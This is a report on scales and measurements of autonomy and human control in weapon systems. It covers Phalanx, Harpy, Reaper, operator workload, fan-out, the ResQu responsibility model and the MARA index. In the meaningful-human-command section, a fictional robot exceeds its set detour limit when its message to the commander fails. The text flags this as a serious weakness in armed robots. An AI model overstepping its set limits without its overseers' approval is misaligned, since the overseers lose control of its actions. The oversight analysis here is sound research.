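Sharkey left out distinctions based on whether the computer reports afterwards, so levels 7 and above on the older scale all fall into his level 5. The assessor has to observe whether a person approves each attack and what that person knows at the time. For level 1, the person must be aware of the target area at the moment of the attack, have enough time to judge whether the attack is necessary and proportionate, and be able to call it off quickly. A crew that approved its targets the day before and can no longer see them would not meet level 1.

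Amoroso and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how much autonomy to allow. Their list of recommendations permits autonomy in target selection up to level 3, but the paragraph introducing it calls for a human to deliberate before any individual attack, which is level 1. The inconsistency matters because they warn that people at level 3 tend to accept the computer's choice, though they present the levels as a basis for discussion and not as absolutes.

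MANTIS, a German system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, is placed at level 5 because it can operate without approval. In routine operation, its crew is said to approve every attack, which is level 3. Both placements are correct, but they describe different modes, so the level depends heavily on which mode is scored.

### Phalanx, Harpy and Reaper on five scales

The table below gives scores for Phalanx in automatic mode, Harpy after launch, and a Reaper whose crew finds and chooses targets from the video without recommendation software. The scores are judgements based on public descriptions.

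| Scale | Phalanx | Harpy | Reaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels, for the decision to attack | 7: it fires before the crew can realistically object, and the crew sees the result | 10, as the nearest fit: it decides whether to attack and no operator is involved | 1: the crew decides and the software carries out the order |
| Four functions: acquire, analyse, decide, act | High on all four: radar and computer handle everything from detection to firing | High on all four: it detects a radar, checks the signal and dives | Medium, low, low, medium: sensors help track, the crew interprets and chooses, and the missile steers after release |
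| AFRL | No level: a gun on a deck flies no mission | 1: it flies a plan loaded before launch | 2: the crew can change its route, and it has a stored plan for a lost link |
| ALFUS: mission, environment, independence | Low, medium, high: it has one task, with fast targets but few other objects around | Low, medium, high: it has one task over unfamiliar ground, and flies above most obstacles | High, high, low: it has varied tasks among civilians and needs a crew throughout |
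| Sharkey's five levels | 5: it needs no approval, and there is too little time for a real veto | 5: no human takes part after launch | 1: the crew deliberates about each target |

The scales differ most strikingly on Harpy and Reaper. The ten levels and Sharkey's five both put Harpy at the most autonomous end and Reaper at the least. The AFRL scale places Reaper above Harpy because it gives higher scores to aircraft that can change their plans and doesn't measure who picks the target. If a pilot steers the Reaper by hand, its score drops to 0 and it falls below Harpy.

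Sharkey's scale and the four functions give Phalanx and Harpy the same result, although a crew can switch Phalanx off after the first burst but cannot stop Harpy. The ten-level scale puts Phalanx at 7 and Harpy at 10, but mostly because Phalanx's crew finds out what happened. Neither number reflects how long the machine operates after the last human decision, which can be hours for Harpy.

Adding up the ALFUS ratings gives an even odder result. With low counted as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, Phalanx and Harpy each get 6 and Reaper gets 7. Reaper ranks as the most autonomous because its missions and surroundings are more demanding, even though it is the only one of the three whose crew chooses every target. NIST's framework doesn't prescribe this sum, but combining three axes into a single number requires some formula, and a simple one can mislead.

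### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

In July 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee of experts that advises the Defense Department, recommended that the department give up autonomy levels. The task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of the subject and found them of little help to designers.

Its main objection, which Boulanin and Verbruggen later made too, was that autonomy varies between functions and over the course of a mission. Because some functions run at the same time, a system can be at several levels at once, so a single level for the whole mission doesn't describe it accurately.

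The task force also thought that autonomy levels led designers to work on the wrong things. The services had turned descriptions of how people and computers share work into roadmaps, with each higher level as a milestone. Designers then added functions to the machine and neglected the screens and tools that would let operators and commanders see what it was doing. According to the task force, the resulting equipment performed well in expected conditions but failed in others, and needed extra staff to compensate.

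People other than engineers also treated autonomy levels as a roadmap. Air & Space Forces Magazine described the Predator and Reaper family as "just a waypoint on the road to fully autonomous systems". That assumes every aircraft will move toward full autonomy, whether or not it suits the aircraft's job. Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez argue in a chapter of the NATO volume *Autonomous Systems*, edited by Williams and Scharre, that many tasks don't require high autonomy and that the best solution combines human and machine control.

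The task force proposed examining a design in three ways instead of assigning it a level. Designers would ask which user each function serves, from the person steering a vehicle to the commander of the whole mission, and how the division of work changes from one phase to the next. They would also record the drawbacks each new function creates elsewhere. For example, software that is excellent in familiar conditions can make the system less able to cope with a surprise. The Pentagon researcher Bornstein (2015) repeated the task force's definition of autonomy and its call for the new framework in a briefing called *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*.

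The evidence for the claim about staffing is weaker than the conceptual argument. The task force reported that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single drone patrol. But it also reported that planners had expected 20 such patrols, and commanders then wanted 85, running around the clock with more demanding surveillance. That much demand could have overwhelmed even a well-designed system, so the staffing figure doesn't show that autonomy levels caused the problem.

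The table supports the main objection, since no single number could describe the autonomy of all a Reaper's functions during one flight. The aircraft may be at AFRL level 0 while its pilot steers by hand and at level 2 while it follows a route. The decision to attack stays at the bottom of both human-control scales throughout. If the radio link fails, the aircraft navigates with nobody in charge, which is close to level 10 for navigation.

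The table also shows how a level could misdirect design. To raise Reaper from AFRL level 2 to level 5, the Air Force would have to spend money on coordination between aircraft. But the four-function row suggests that the crew's hardest work may be interpreting the video, which a higher AFRL level would not make easier.

### Levels rated by function

Defenders of autonomy levels can accept most of this criticism and still keep a scale. If the problem is that one number covers too many functions, the assessor can score each function separately. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a version of this twelve years before the task force reported.

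*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes another example, an aviation scale that runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (autonomous). The scale rates five pilot tasks separately: controlling the aircraft, navigating, communicating, managing its systems and making command decisions. A Reaper on a preplanned route could therefore get a fairly high rating for navigation and a low one for command decisions.

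Hobbs and colleagues also warn against treating an autonomy level as a sign of maturity. An autonomy level describes how people and machines divide the work, while a readiness level measures how far the technology has progressed towards proven use. An untested prototype can therefore have a higher autonomy level than a remotely piloted aircraft that has flown thousands of times.

Amoroso and colleagues blame talk of "levels of autonomy" for some of the confusion in the UN negotiations, but they also propose five levels of their own. Theirs cover only the selection and attack of targets, and describe what the human does instead of how sophisticated the machine is.

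This approach works better on the three weapons than the task force's criticism might suggest. Both the ten levels and Sharkey's five put Reaper at the bottom and the other two weapons at or near the top when applied only to the decision to attack, in one stated mode. The strange AFRL result also disappears, because it came from rating flight planning. Different phases and modes can have separate entries, so MANTIS would have one for routine operation and another for automatic operation.

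Rating each function in every phase and mode adds paperwork. A weapon with four functions, three phases and two modes needs 24 ratings. A legal reviewer could rate only the critical functions, plus any others whose failure would affect the choice of target, but an engineer may need all 24.

Rating by function still leaves Phalanx and Harpy tied at Sharkey's level 5 for target selection. To separate them, the assessor must also record how far and for how long each weapon can act after the last human decision, and whether anyone can stop it in that time.

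The task force's concern about people and machines as a team also still applies, because an autonomy level stays the same when operators stop checking the targets they approve. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation to the UN talks, which said that such an operator exercises little, if any, judgement. Only measuring the operator's work could reveal the problem.

Rating autonomy levels by function is therefore a sound way to classify who does what, but a poor way to judge whether that arrangement works. The task force was right to reject a single number for the whole machine, but its argument doesn't justify abandoning levels, especially for treaty negotiators, who need a short description that other governments can check.

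### Why the driving levels work on roads

The best-known autonomy scale is for cars and is published by SAE, an engineering body that sets vehicle standards. At levels 0 to 2 a person drives, with help from features such as lane centring and automatic emergency braking. At level 3 the system drives in limited conditions but may alert the person to take over. At level 4 it also drives only in limited conditions but never requires a person to take over, so the car may not have a steering wheel. At level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could.

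The SAE levels have legal consequences. For example, California has used levels 3 to 5 to define which cars need a permit for autonomous testing on public roads. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites the SAE scale as evidence that levels can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice where safety is critical.

The SAE scale avoids part of the task force's objection because it rates a feature in use rather than the car as a whole. The same car can have a level 2 feature for city streets and a level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams. The scale also covers a single task, driving, which people understand in roughly the same way.

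Roads help in other ways. A manufacturer can state the conditions in which a feature works, such as dry motorways below a certain speed, and expect those conditions to be common. Other drivers make mistakes but seldom try to fool the software. If something goes wrong, the car can usually slow down and stop. Regulators can collect crash reports and compare them with the distance driven, and they can tell from the level whether a person or the system was supposed to be driving.

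An armed drone has few of these advantages. Its manufacturer can state the conditions it needs, but an enemy will try to disrupt them by jamming the radio link, hiding vehicles or setting out decoys. The task also varies much more. Hitting a warship, finding a sniper and defending a convoy all count as attacking a target, but they require different information and legal judgements.

Military robots also have no general equivalent of a self-driving car stopping at the roadside. The closest is a rule in the Pentagon's 2012 directive that an autonomous weapon should break off an attack or ask for further instructions if it can't complete the attack in line with its operator's intentions. Asking requires a working radio link, which the enemy may attack first. Breaking off is safer for people near the target, but a gun that stops firing at an incoming missile leaves the crew exposed. Evidence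 is also scarcer than for cars, because battles are rarer than car journeys and armies keep most of their records secret.

Governments also treat autonomy in cars and weapons differently. Firlej and Taeihagh note that the US Department of Transportation no longer assumes a car needs a human driver, whereas the Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. A higher driving level can therefore be a goal that regulators help companies reach. Many governments want a weapons scale mainly to mark a limit, which gives manufacturers a reason to argue that their products belong at a lower level.

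Close-in defences such as Phalanx operate in the conditions most like those on a road. Amoroso and colleagues would permit level 5 only for systems that work in structured, predictable and fairly uncluttered surroundings, operate from a fixed base, target munitions and not people, and have an operator ready to shut them down. These limits serve the same purpose as a car maker's statement of where a feature may be used. They suggest that a weapons rule can use autonomy levels if it also specifies the target and the setting. A rule that permitted "level 5" without those limits would permit Harpy as well as Phalanx.

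### Scales proposed since 2025

No new autonomy scale specifically for military drones appears to have been officially adopted in 2025 or 2026. The capability-by-capability approach that Conn and colleagues recommended in 2025 does not include another scale for rating whole weapons.

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues published their framework for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks such as writing code or making payments. It borrows five autonomy levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the first level the user directs every action, at the fourth the agent asks for permission only in specified risky situations, and at the fifth the user can only watch. An agent at the fifth level is placed in the highest risk tier, whatever its other scores.

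Naming levels after the user's role is useful for weapons because it directs attention to what the person can still do. But the scale would need changes before anyone applied it to drones. Its top level assumes that the user can at least observe the agent, which Harpy's crew may not be able to do. Phalanx doesn't fit well either, because its crew doesn't approve individual shots but can do more than watch.

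## Measuring how the operator and the robot work together

Suppose two soldiers supervise patrol robots at the airfield. The robots' software selects a target and a soldier must approve every shot, which is level 3 on Sharkey's scale. The soldier at the north gate watches one robot, has a minute to judge each alert and can point a second camera at the scene. The soldier in the control room watches ten robots and has five seconds per alert. Their robots have the same autonomy level, but only the soldier at the gate has a realistic chance of telling an intruder from a mechanic.

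The public seems to care about human control of lethal force. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, in which fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in every country. The paper adds that a person who is formally in the loop must also be able to understand the system, monitor it and step in. These abilities depend on the operator, the control screen and how many other jobs the operator has, so an assessor has to measure them with people at the controls.

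### Interventions, veto time and workload

An interaction indicator is a measurable property of how the operator and robot work together. Interventions per hour are the easiest to count, because the control station can log every command, and ALFUS uses similar counts on its human-independence axis. But if an operator intervenes only twice an hour, the robot may be reliable or the operator may have stopped watching. The assessor should record who started each intervention and why, and count help with steering separately from corrections to a target. Someone should also review the recordings and mark when the operator should have intervened but didn't.

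The time available for a veto runs from when an alert appears on the screen to the last moment a stop command would still work. Radio delay shortens it because the picture arrives late and the command takes time to get back. Within that time, the operator must understand the alert, decide and press the control. Operators' response times vary in timed trials, and the slow ones matter most. If operators need 35 seconds on average but one in ten needs more than 70, a 60-second window is too short for at least a tenth of decisions. Training is unlikely to make a Phalanx crew fast enough, because the crew has only seconds.

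Workload is the share of an operator's capacity that the job takes up. Operators can rate it on a questionnaire, but a secondary task lets the assessor count how much extra work they complete. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, suggest mental arithmetic, a made-up phone conversation, sorting objects or reading email. If a new control screen lets operators solve more sums while they drive the robot equally well, it has freed some of their attention. Olsen and Goodrich cite an experiment in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot by remote control. With the more autonomous control scheme, people completed many more secondary tasks and drove slightly better, although the experiment had very few participants.

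A low workload can be a problem too. According to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), people supervise machines better when they are actively involved, for example in searching for an object, and they struggle to stay attentive when they only watch. A guard with almost nothing to do may react more slowly than one who is moderately busy. A workload score therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

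### Situation awareness and trust

Situation awareness is how well the operator understands what is happening around the robot and what is likely to happen next. To test it, an assessor can pause a simulator without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator where each robot is, which way the person by the fence is walking and where the friendly patrol has gone. The score is the share of correct answers. The assessor can't pause a real mission, but can time how long operators take to respond correctly after an unexpected handover.

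These tests examine only the human. Hepworth and colleagues note that research on "shared understanding" between people and robots uses questionnaires and scales to measure the human's understanding, but that nobody has measured or formally defined the machine's. The right questions also change as a mission develops. An operator may know where the robot is but wrongly believe that it will treat a raised white cloth as surrender. The assessor should also ask operators to predict what the robot will do, then run the scenario and compare their predictions with what it does.

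Operators who trust a robot too much assume its information is correct and fail to check it, which is called over-trust or automation bias. Operators who trust it too little (under-trust) ignore useful information or override the robot without good reason, often because it has raised too many false alarms.

A simple agreement rate can't show whether an operator's trust matches the machine's reliability. Suppose the software makes 200 target recommendations in a trial, and 20 of them are wrong:

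| | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 180 of 180 | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Operator B | 162 of 180 | 5 of 20 | 83.5% |

Operator A agrees with the machine more often, but Operator B prevents 15 wrongful attacks. Operator B also rejects 18 genuine targets, and a commander may or may not find that trade-off acceptable.

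Good recognition software makes few mistakes, so the assessor has to plant some to test whether the operator catches them. A handful is not enough, because an operator who catches all of ten planted errors could still miss about a quarter of such errors in the long run, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Trust also changes with experience. Hepworth and colleagues cite combined analyses of earlier studies in which the robot's performance and attributes influenced trust more than the operator or the surroundings did. An update that changes the software's accuracy is therefore a reason to repeat the test.

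### Fan-out on an armed patrol

Armies hope that autonomy will let one person handle several robots. Olsen and Goodrich offer a way to estimate how many. Neglect time is how long a robot performs acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can handle:

**Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time**

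To measure neglect time, the assessor puts the robot in a random place, gives it a random goal and times how long it keeps making acceptable progress. The assessor has to decide beforehand what counts as acceptable, such as a minimum speed towards the goal.

Say an armed patrol robot drives for 270 seconds before it meets something it can't get around, and the operator needs 30 seconds to guide it past. The fan-out is (270 + 30) ÷ 30, or 10. Each robot takes a tenth of the operator's time, so ten robots take all of it. The result depends on several assumptions:

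- The robots need help at different times, so none of them has to wait.
- The operator notices each problem at once and loses no time in switching between robots.
- An interaction takes as long with ten robots as with one.
- The robots work independently, and there is enough work for all of them.

Olsen and Goodrich themselves doubt the third assumption, because an operator with more robots has more to remember about each one. They also point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. If the patrol robots drove at half speed, they would take 540 seconds to reach the same obstacles. The fan-out would rise to 19, but those 19 robots would patrol no more ground than ten at full speed.

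Interaction time is hard to measure because a log records button presses but not the thinking that comes before them. One solution is to measure fan-out directly and calculate interaction time from it, as Olsen and Wood do in *Fan-out*. The assessor gives an operator more robots than anyone could manage and counts, at regular intervals, how many are working acceptably. If the average is six and each robot's full cycle lasts 300 seconds, each interaction takes the operator 50 seconds, not the 30 in the log. This method can underestimate the operator's ability if the robots get in each other's way.

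In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found another reason why fan-out estimates are too high. Neglect time mixes how long a robot can work alone with how long its operator thinks it can. They separated these in a new model and tested it against the two most common models, both of which overestimated fan-out. In the new model, the robot's ability sets the upper limit, and the fan-out achieved falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate.

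On the patrol, an operator who didn't trust the robots might check each one after 120 seconds instead of 270. The fan-out would then fall to (120 + 30) ÷ 30, or 5. An operator who thought the robots could manage alone for 400 seconds would leave each one stuck for more than two minutes, with part of the fence unguarded. Both mistakes reduce the number of robots the operator can really handle. The assessor can express either mistake in seconds, which makes this one of the more precise measures of misplaced trust.

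### When several target alerts arrive together

An army that knew about these problems might give its operator only five robots, which would leave half of their time free. Then a group climbs the fence and three robots send target alerts at once. For each alert, the operator needs 15 seconds to work out where the robot is and what it is looking at, then 40 seconds to decide whether the person is an intruder. Each robot can keep its target in view for 60 seconds.

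| Alert | Operator starts | Operator decides | Within 60 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North fence | 0 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Fuel store | 55 seconds | 110 seconds | No |
| Main gate | 110 seconds | 165 seconds | No |

If the robots need approval to fire, the people at the fuel store and the gate disappear from view without being shot. If the robots instead fire after 60 seconds unless the operator objects, they attack two people nobody has assessed. The three alerts would hardly change the operator's average workload, because they take up less than 1 per cent of an eight-hour shift. The number of armed robots an operator can safely supervise depends on how many alerts can arrive together and how long each one can wait.

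*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009) distinguishes three delays that the simple formula leaves out or hides. A drone waits while the operator understands and solves its problem, is busy with other drones, or takes in a new situation. In the example, the robot at the main gate waits 110 seconds while the operator is busy, then 15 seconds while the operator works out what is going on and 40 seconds while the operator decides.

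These delays can greatly reduce the number of robots one operator can control. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added them to a simulation of one operator with several identical, independent drones. The predicted number fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because of lost situation awareness. It fell by 36 per cent even in a highly automated system where the operator dealt only with exceptions. As an illustration, the same reductions would cut the ten patrol robots to about three and six respectively, though the size of the effect depends on the mission and the equipment.

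A staffing formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which Boulanin and colleagues report, requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one additional safety officer. Ten robots with one payload each would need 21 people, whereas the fan-out estimate required one. Fan-out measures how many robots one person can attend to, while Murphy and Burke want different people to watch the targets, the surroundings and the machines. Their formula doesn't account for how autonomous the robots are, so it probably overestimates the staff needed for simple jobs. But it does account for the fact that someone studying a target can't also watch the rest of the airfield.

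An assessor can look for operator overload in a simulator before anyone deploys the robots. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulator in which one operator protects an asset from several enemies at once with a mixed team of air, surface and underwater vehicles. For the patrol, the assessor could increase the number of simultaneous alerts until operators began to miss the deadline, then set the limit below that point. Crandall and Cummings's *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* recommends sets of measurements because one measurement is unlikely to be enough. The patrol needs at least its fan-out and its limit on simultaneous alerts, and the limit matters more for safety.

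### The ResQu model

Even an operator with plenty of time may have little influence over what the weapon does. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) estimate this influence using information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. They measure causal responsibility, the human's actual contribution to the outcome, rather than legal or moral blame.

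The model compares how uncertain the outcome is before and after someone learns what the machine recommended. If the recommendation reveals everything about what will happen, the human adds nothing. If it reveals nothing, the human determines the outcome alone. The calculation has four steps:

1. Record the machine's recommendation (Y) and the outcome (Z) for a large number of objects. In the simplest case, Y is "target" or "not target", and Z is "attacked" or "not attacked".
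2. Calculate the uncertainty of the outcome, which information theorists call entropy and write as H(Z). If the weapon attacks a proportion *p* of the objects, H(Z) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). The result is 1 when attacks and non-attacks are equally common, and 0 when the outcome is always the same.
3. Make the same calculation separately for the objects labelled "target" and those labelled "not target", and average the two results according to how many objects have each label. This gives H(Z|Y), the uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known.
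4. Divide H(Z|Y) by H(Z).

Suppose the patrol software examines 1,000 objects and labels 200 of them as targets. The operator, who must formally approve every shot, approves 198 and rejects 2, and never attacks any of the other 800 objects. The weapon therefore attacks 19.8 per cent of the objects, which gives an uncertainty, H(Z), of 0.718. The operator approves 99 per cent of the objects labelled "target", so the uncertainty among those is 0.081, and there is none among the rest. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.081, or 0.016, and dividing this by 0.718 gives about 0.02. The operator therefore contributed only about 2 per cent to the pattern of attacks, despite approving every shot.

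| Attacks approved, out of 200 recommended | H(Z) | H(Z\|Y) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.722 | 0 | 0% |
| 198 | 0.718 | 0.016 | 2% |
| 140 | 0.584 | 0.176 | 30% |

Douer and Meyer didn't have records like these from a real weapon, so they calculated the probabilities for an imaginary one. They assumed that one in five of the objects it encountered was a real target, and that the operator and the machine each had their own imperfect evidence, such as a camera picture and a radar signal. They also assumed that the operator knew how good the machine was, weighted its advice appropriately and valued the outcomes as its designers did.

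The human share then depended mostly on who was better at telling targets from other objects. When the machine's ability was more than twice the human's, the human share was below 20 per cent, and above three times it was close to zero. When the machine had less than a third of the human's ability, the human was responsible for almost everything. When the two were equally good, the human share was 40 to 60 per cent if both were accurate and 60 to 80 per cent if both were poor, because the human has little reason to follow a poor machine. A high human share therefore doesn't show that the weapon chooses its targets well.

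Differences in values also raised the share. With a machine three times as good as the human, it rose from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent when the two had very different standards for how much evidence an attack required. A cautious operator may therefore have real influence over a superior machine by refusing attacks that its designers would have accepted.

Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading, because the human may be blamed for outcomes he or she barely influenced. They expect that future weapons will almost certainly outperform people at tasks such as distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. Boulanin and colleagues, however, say that machines can beat people at narrow recognition tasks but still struggle to recognise intent and context. If so, a machine might contribute nearly everything to finding a radar but much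 less to deciding whether an armed man is surrendering.

The score also measures only how much the human changes the pattern of attacks, not whether the human pays attention or makes the weapon more lawful. An operator who carefully checks 200 correct recommendations and approves them all gets zero, the same as one who approves them without looking. An operator who rejects 60 of 200 recommendations at random gets 30 per cent, as does one who rejects 60 for good reasons. An assessor should therefore read the score together with the error-catching rate from the trust test.

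An older formula that Douer and Meyer discuss gives almost the opposite result for a single shot. It sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice made the difference. If an attack requires the operator's approval, nothing else has to change, so N is 0 and the operator's responsibility is 100 per cent. The same person can therefore have full responsibility for one attack and a 2 per cent share in the overall pattern of attacks. The older formula would probably be more relevant to a court investigating a particular death, while ResQu would be more useful to a designer comparing two control stations.

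Douer and Meyer found that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same share of responsibility, but their model leaves out time. In the example of the three alerts at the airfield, an operator who is too busy to respond prevents a shot when in the loop but allows it when on the loop. The model also assumes that the behaviour of the people, the machine and the surroundings stays stable. That is doubtful in a war, and an assessor would have to repeat the calculation as operators gained experience. Douer and Meyer mention a first experiment in which the model predicted how much responsibility users actually took on, but they call for more comparison with human performance.

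### Patriot and the evidence on automation bias

Patriot, an American air-defence system, can engage aircraft and missiles automatically under human supervision. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing their crews.

Boulanin and colleagues attribute both shootings to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which someone who has only been watching a machine can't regain enough awareness to act properly in an emergency. They cite John Hawley, a specialist in human-machine interaction at the US Army Research Laboratory, who recalled the commander in charge of the Patriots asking how a crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". One minute is less than 0.1 per cent of a day, so measurements averaged over the day would have missed the period that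 mattered.

The shootings show that human supervision can fail with fatal consequences, but two incidents are too few to establish how often it does. The explanation is an expert's diagnosis after the event, not a measurement of what the crews knew. Inattention can be only part of the cause, because the system or its crew must first have mistaken a friendly aircraft for a threat.

Hawley's remedy is to teach operators how the weapon works, where it is unreliable and what to do in rare or unexpected cases. He warns that an untrained operator is just "a warm body" at the controls. An assessor can test operators by including a friendly aircraft with a faulty identification signal, or a similar trap, in a long and otherwise uneventful exercise. In a short test, a crew that expects trouble would look more vigilant than it is.

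Research on supervising automated systems, much of it from civil aviation, supports part of this explanation. Boulanin and colleagues report that the more reliable people believe a system to be, the less carefully they monitor it, especially when they have several tasks or systems to manage. The errors that reliable software still makes can therefore be harder to catch. An assessor can't use this general tendency to calculate an error rate for a particular gun crew.

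Military crews have also trusted their machines too little. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew used its Aegis air-defence system to shoot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in 1988. A rule that simply encouraged operators to overrule their machines could therefore also lead to deaths.

A useful experiment on military automation bias needs a comparison group. The assessor would randomly assign trained crews to judge the same targets with or without software recommendations, some of which would be wrong. If crews with recommendations attacked 12 of 100 protected objects and crews without them attacked 5, the seven extra attacks would be evidence of automation bias. Without the comparison group, the assessor couldn't tell whether crews attacked protected objects because of the software or because the objects were hard to recognise.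 The crews should also work at realistic speed and with their usual number of robots, because multitasking makes over-trust more likely.

### Meaningful human command

Most of these indicators concern an operator who watches a weapon and may have to step in. Hepworth and colleagues think this is the wrong model for highly autonomous robots. Constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and waiting for a human decision loses the speed that made the robot attractive. Under their alternative, meaningful human command, commanders would give robots a purpose and limits instead of detailed instructions, much as many Western armies already direct soldiers.

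One illustration is a fictional ground robot that has to take a wounded soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes. The commander chooses one that is partly hidden by trees and tells the robot to put concealment before speed. The robot must report if the risk of detection rises above the normal limit, or if a detour would lengthen the journey by more than 5 per cent. On the way, dust threatens to give away its position, so it slows down without asking permission, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey.

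A fallen tree then blocks the track. The only suitable detour adds 7 per cent, so the robot sends a message to the commander, but the message doesn't get through. The robot takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it later.

The robot went beyond its limit when nobody could reach it. This is probably the right outcome for a medical evacuation, but it would be a serious weakness in an armed robot, because an enemy could remove the human from the decision by jamming the link. A commander of armed robots would need some limits that the robot could never relax, such as the boundary of the airfield, and a rule to stop firing after a set time without contact.

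An assessor can test limits like these in advance, which is one advantage they have over control at the moment of firing. The assessor could block the radio link in 500 simulated patrols and count how often the robot fired outside its area, continued for too long or failed to send a required report. Commanders who can't predict the robot's behavior well have little control over it, even if their orders are clearly written. The assessor could therefore also give commanders an order and a situation, ask them to predict what the robot would do and count the correct answers.

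There is still little evidence for meaningful human command. The story describes a machine that doesn't exist, and Hepworth and colleagues say that measuring and modelling the concept's principles for machines are among the main technical challenges. They cite a study in which American military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the robots than in teams where the machine gave the directions, but this preference doesn't show whether the cadets could command a robot well.

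Command can be combined with control at the moment of firing. A robot that operates within tested limits might ask for approval before each shot whenever the link works and there is enough time. If it can't ask, it may do only what the limits allow. An assessor should score these two situations separately, because good results with a working link don't show what happens without one.

### A score sheet for the patrol robot

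The sheet below has a separate entry for each result. The assessor should enter the number of trials beside each one and, where an average could mislead, also the slowest or worst tenth of the results.

| Indicator | What to record | Can it be measured before deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per hour | Requests for help, target corrections and missed interventions | Partly: exercises give a rate, but an enemy may change it |
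| Time for a veto | Time available and time needed, including radio delay | Time needed, yes; time available only for specified targets and distances |
| Workload | Performance on a secondary task, in quiet and busy periods | Yes, in a simulator, although real danger may add stress |
| Situation awareness | Correct answers after an unexpected pause, and time to take over | Yes, but long, uneventful shifts are expensive to reproduce |
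| Trust | Share of correct and of planted wrong recommendations accepted | Yes, but it needs repeating as operators gain experience |
| Robots per operator | Fan-out, and the most simultaneous alerts handled in time | Yes, for the number and timing of alerts in the test |
| Human share (ResQu) | How much the operator changes the pattern of attacks | Provisionally: the proportion of real targets in combat may differ |
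| Command limits | Violations with and without a radio link, and correct predictions | Yes, for the situations that the assessor thought to include |

The best candidates for requirements before deployment are how long an operator needs to veto an action, how they handle simultaneous alerts and how they respond to planted errors. An army can test all three with its own crews, and a failure in any of them points to a specific problem, such as too many robots or too little training. Interventions per hour and the ResQu share are better for monitoring after deployment, because a low value can mean either that the machine is excellent or that the operator has stopped checking it.

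## Combining indicators into one number: the MARA index

The patrol robot's score sheet has eight separate entries, which suits an army deciding how many robots to give one soldier. A diplomat who wants to compare a sentry gun with an aircraft and a swarm of boats would find it easier to use an index, a single number calculated from several scored indicators. The Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) is a detailed attempt to build such an index for weapons.

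### Who built MARA, and for what

Five researchers published MARA in December 2015. Marcel Dickow and Anja Dahlmann worked at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) in Berlin, Christian Alwardt at a peace research institute in Hamburg, Niklas Schörnig at another in Frankfurt, and Frank Sauer at the Bundeswehr University Munich. The three institutes each issued the study as a working paper. Germany's Foreign Office paid for the research, but the opinions are the researchers' own. They discussed their estimates at length with a group of experts, but SWP does not review its working papers the way it reviews its research papers.

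By then, states had held two informal meetings on autonomous weapons in Geneva, and it was still unclear what a ban or a rule would cover. One popular suggestion was to require "meaningful human control", but nobody had a clear idea of what that meant. Dickow and colleagues thought a rule should also consider how much damage a weapon can do and how well it understands its surroundings. Their definition of risk therefore combines the loss of human control with military potential.

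### Fourteen indicators in five groups

MARA has fourteen indicators, which the authors call "vectors" although each is just a number from 1 to 10. A higher number always means more risk as the authors define it, so a weapon with no human control scores 10 for human control, not 1.

| Group | Indicator | Score of 1 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical (VP) | Range | Cannot move | Reaches space |
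| | Running time without maintenance | Under a minute | Over ten years |
| | Top speed | Cannot move | 7–8 km per second |
| Armament (VA) | Weapon range | No reach | Reaches space |
| | Kill radius | Only the target | Over 100 km |
| | Kill cycles | One | Unlimited, as with a laser |
| Human control (VH) | Actual human control | Full remote piloting | None |
| Information processing (VIP) | Sensor coverage (VIP1) | A tenth of the surrounding sphere | The whole sphere |
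| | Kinds of sensor (VIP2) | One | Ten or more |
| | Navigation (VIP3) | Can only turn | Makes strategic decisions |
| | Target discrimination (VIP4) | None | Ranks targets by strategic value |
| Exposure to hacking (VE) | Distance from which someone can attack the link | Zero, because it is a cable | 36,000 km, by satellite |
| | Spread of the signal | Confined to a cable | All directions |
| | Encryption | Strategic grade | None |

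The physical indicators describe how far and how fast the machine can go and how long it can keep running. Running time matters most when something goes wrong, because a machine that can run for a week can malfunction for that long. The steps on the scoring scales are very uneven. One step on the range scale covers 10 to 500 kilometres, so a small battlefield drone and Harpy get the same score.

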